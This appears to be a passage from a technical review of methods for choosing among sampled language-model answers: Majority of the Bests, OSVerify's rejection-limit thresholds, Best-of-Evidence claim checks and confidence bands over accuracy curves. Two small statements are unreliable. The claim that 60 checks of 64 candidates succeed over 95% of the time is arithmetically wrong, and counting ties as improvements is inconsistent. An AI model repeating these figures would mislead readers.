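Rakhsha and colleagues tested three generators, two reward models and five benchmarks, with 128 answers per question. They report that the method improved on best-of-N in 25 of the 30 combinations, although two of those were ties. The largest gain was 11.4 points, and none of the five losses exceeded one point. These results are typical of the range, and the last row uses a newer reward model that they tested separately:

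| Benchmark, generator and reward model | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Majority of the Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B, ArmoRM | 51.6% | 60.7% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| MMLU-Pro chemistry, Qwen2.5-3B, GRM | 49.0% | 52.5% | 53.1% | 56.5% |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-9B, ArmoRM | 84.2% | 80.6% | 80.8% | 83.3% |
| CommonsenseQA, Llama-3.1-8B, GRM | 78.1% | 75.8% | 36.4% | 78.5% |
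| MMLU-Pro mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B, Skywork | 60.1% | 63.0% | 69.5% | 66.0% |

With the newer reward model, the weighted vote scored higher than Majority of the Bests in 5 of 15 combinations. A weighted vote can therefore be better when the size of a score is informative, but it risks a collapse that the rank-based method avoids.

Neither method needs labelled answers once the verifier exists, though a developer needs some to find out which method works better on a given task. Neither helps when the verifier also gives a common wrong answer a high score.

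### A limit on rejecting valid answers

In some work, throwing away a right answer is the worst error. If only a few of a thousand candidate proofs are valid, a mathematician may prefer to read some bad ones rather than miss a discovery. This is why OSVerify, the method of Nie and colleagues, works within a limit on the share of valid proofs it may reject. The number of proofs a reviewer must read for each valid one found is

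1 + (1 − p)f / (pt),

where p is the share of candidates that are valid.

To set the threshold, a developer scores a sample of proofs known to be valid and finds the strictest threshold that stays within the limit. This mainly requires valid examples, which are scarce for the problems where the method is most useful. Nie and colleagues suggest using a small sample or borrowing a threshold from similar problems, but they don't study how reliable such a threshold is.

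A very low limit on the share of valid proofs rejected makes the threshold depend on one or two unusual proofs. On the competition problems described earlier, OSVerify rejected 87% of invalid proofs at a 10% limit, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points when Nie and colleagues resampled the data. When it could reject no valid proofs, it rejected 72% of invalid ones on average, with a standard deviation of 22 points.

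A developer needs more data to guarantee a limit on the share of future valid proofs rejected than to meet that limit on past ones. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at the lowest score among n valid proofs. If future proofs resemble the sample, the chance that this threshold will reject more than 5% of future valid proofs is 0.95^n, which is below 5% only when n is at least 59.

The limit also does not control the false positive rate. With a 5% limit, OSVerify has a 40% false positive rate on research problems. If 5% of the candidate proofs are valid, only about 11% of the accepted proofs would be valid. A reviewer may be willing to read about nine proofs to find a valid one, but a system that returned an accepted proof without review would usually be wrong, so it needs a limit on false positives instead.

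### Checking parts of an answer

A checker can sometimes test some of an answer's claims even when no checker can judge the whole answer. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to questions about medical images. A model writes 16 candidate answers, and the system extracts their claims, such as which organ the image shows or what the main finding is. It records which candidates assert each claim and which deny it, so one check can raise some candidates' scores and lower others'. At each step, the system picks the check with the largest expected improvement in the final choice relative to the resources it uses.

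Checking claims that several candidates share can, in principle, greatly reduce the number of checks needed. If 64 candidates represent every combination of six yes/no claims, six perfect checks, one per claim, identify the right candidate. Testing whole candidates one at a time takes 60 checks to succeed more than 95% of the time.

The measured gains were much smaller. Accuracy on four sets of medical questions was 0.26 to 0.58 points higher than with a majority vote, and the 95% interval for the gain excluded zero on two of them. Carefully chosen checks were clearly better than random ones on only one set, where the random checks did worse than the majority vote.

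Weak checks explain much of this. Zhang and colleagues measured how well each kind of check separated correct candidates from wrong ones, where a score of 0.5 means no separation. A model's judgments of single claims scored between 0.50 and 0.54, and its judgments of whole answers scored between 0.61 and 0.72. The researchers estimated these values from labelled answers to the same questions they then used to test the system, so even the small gains may be overestimated.

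Partial checks don't help with a claim that all the leading candidates agree on, and they can't supply a missing answer. On the hardest set, the majority vote was wrong on 1,333 questions, and for 706 of those, none of the 16 candidates was correct.

### How far to trust an accuracy curve

A developer can also measure accuracy at each number of draws and pick the number with the highest accuracy. But a number can look best by chance, and this becomes more likely as more are compared. If the developer compares 64 numbers of draws, an error margin calculated for each one separately doesn't account for having picked the best.

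*Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) describes a way to put a band around the whole accuracy curve. With 95% confidence, the band contains the true accuracy at every number of draws. The developer can then rule out any budget whose upper limit is below another budget's lower limit. If the developer chooses the budget with the highest lower limit, its accuracy will fall short of the best by at most the full width of the band.

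In each round, the method draws a new series of answers to every benchmark question. Comparing two rounds on the same question shows how much chance affects the selected answer. Differences in difficulty between questions don't widen the uncertainty band, because the list of questions is fixed. Once the band is narrow enough for the largest budgets, later rounds draw fewer answers.

In a test on 100 MMLU-Pro questions with up to 64 draws, GPT-6 Luna wrote the answers and its average token probability served as the verifier's score. Estimating a band of about ±3 points took 79,133 answers and cost $1.91, compared with 192,000 answers and $4.61 for a standard design. Only 6,160 correctness labels were needed, because the selected answer changes only when a new one gets the highest score so far.

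Coverage rose from 73.6% with one draw to 96.0% with 64, but highest-score selection reached only 76.7% and majority voting 78.7%. The bands show that coverage at 64 draws exceeds the accuracy of highest-score selection by more than 12 points, but they are too wide to show which budget is best for that selection rule, whose accuracy rose by only about three points in total.

A developer may not need such precision. Across 185 other combinations of answers and verifiers, the median curve was within about three points of its best accuracy by the tenth draw. For a rougher estimate, with a band of ±6 points, the method used more answers than the most efficient alternative in all of these combinations, with a median of 40% more.

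The band covers only errors due to random sampling. If the answer key is wrong, the method certifies a wrong curve. The guarantee also applies only to the questions on the list. The paper gives a conservative way to extend it to new questions of the same kind, but this adds about 20 points to each side of the band for 100 questions and 64 budgets. Reducing that addition to two points would take 10,000 questions.
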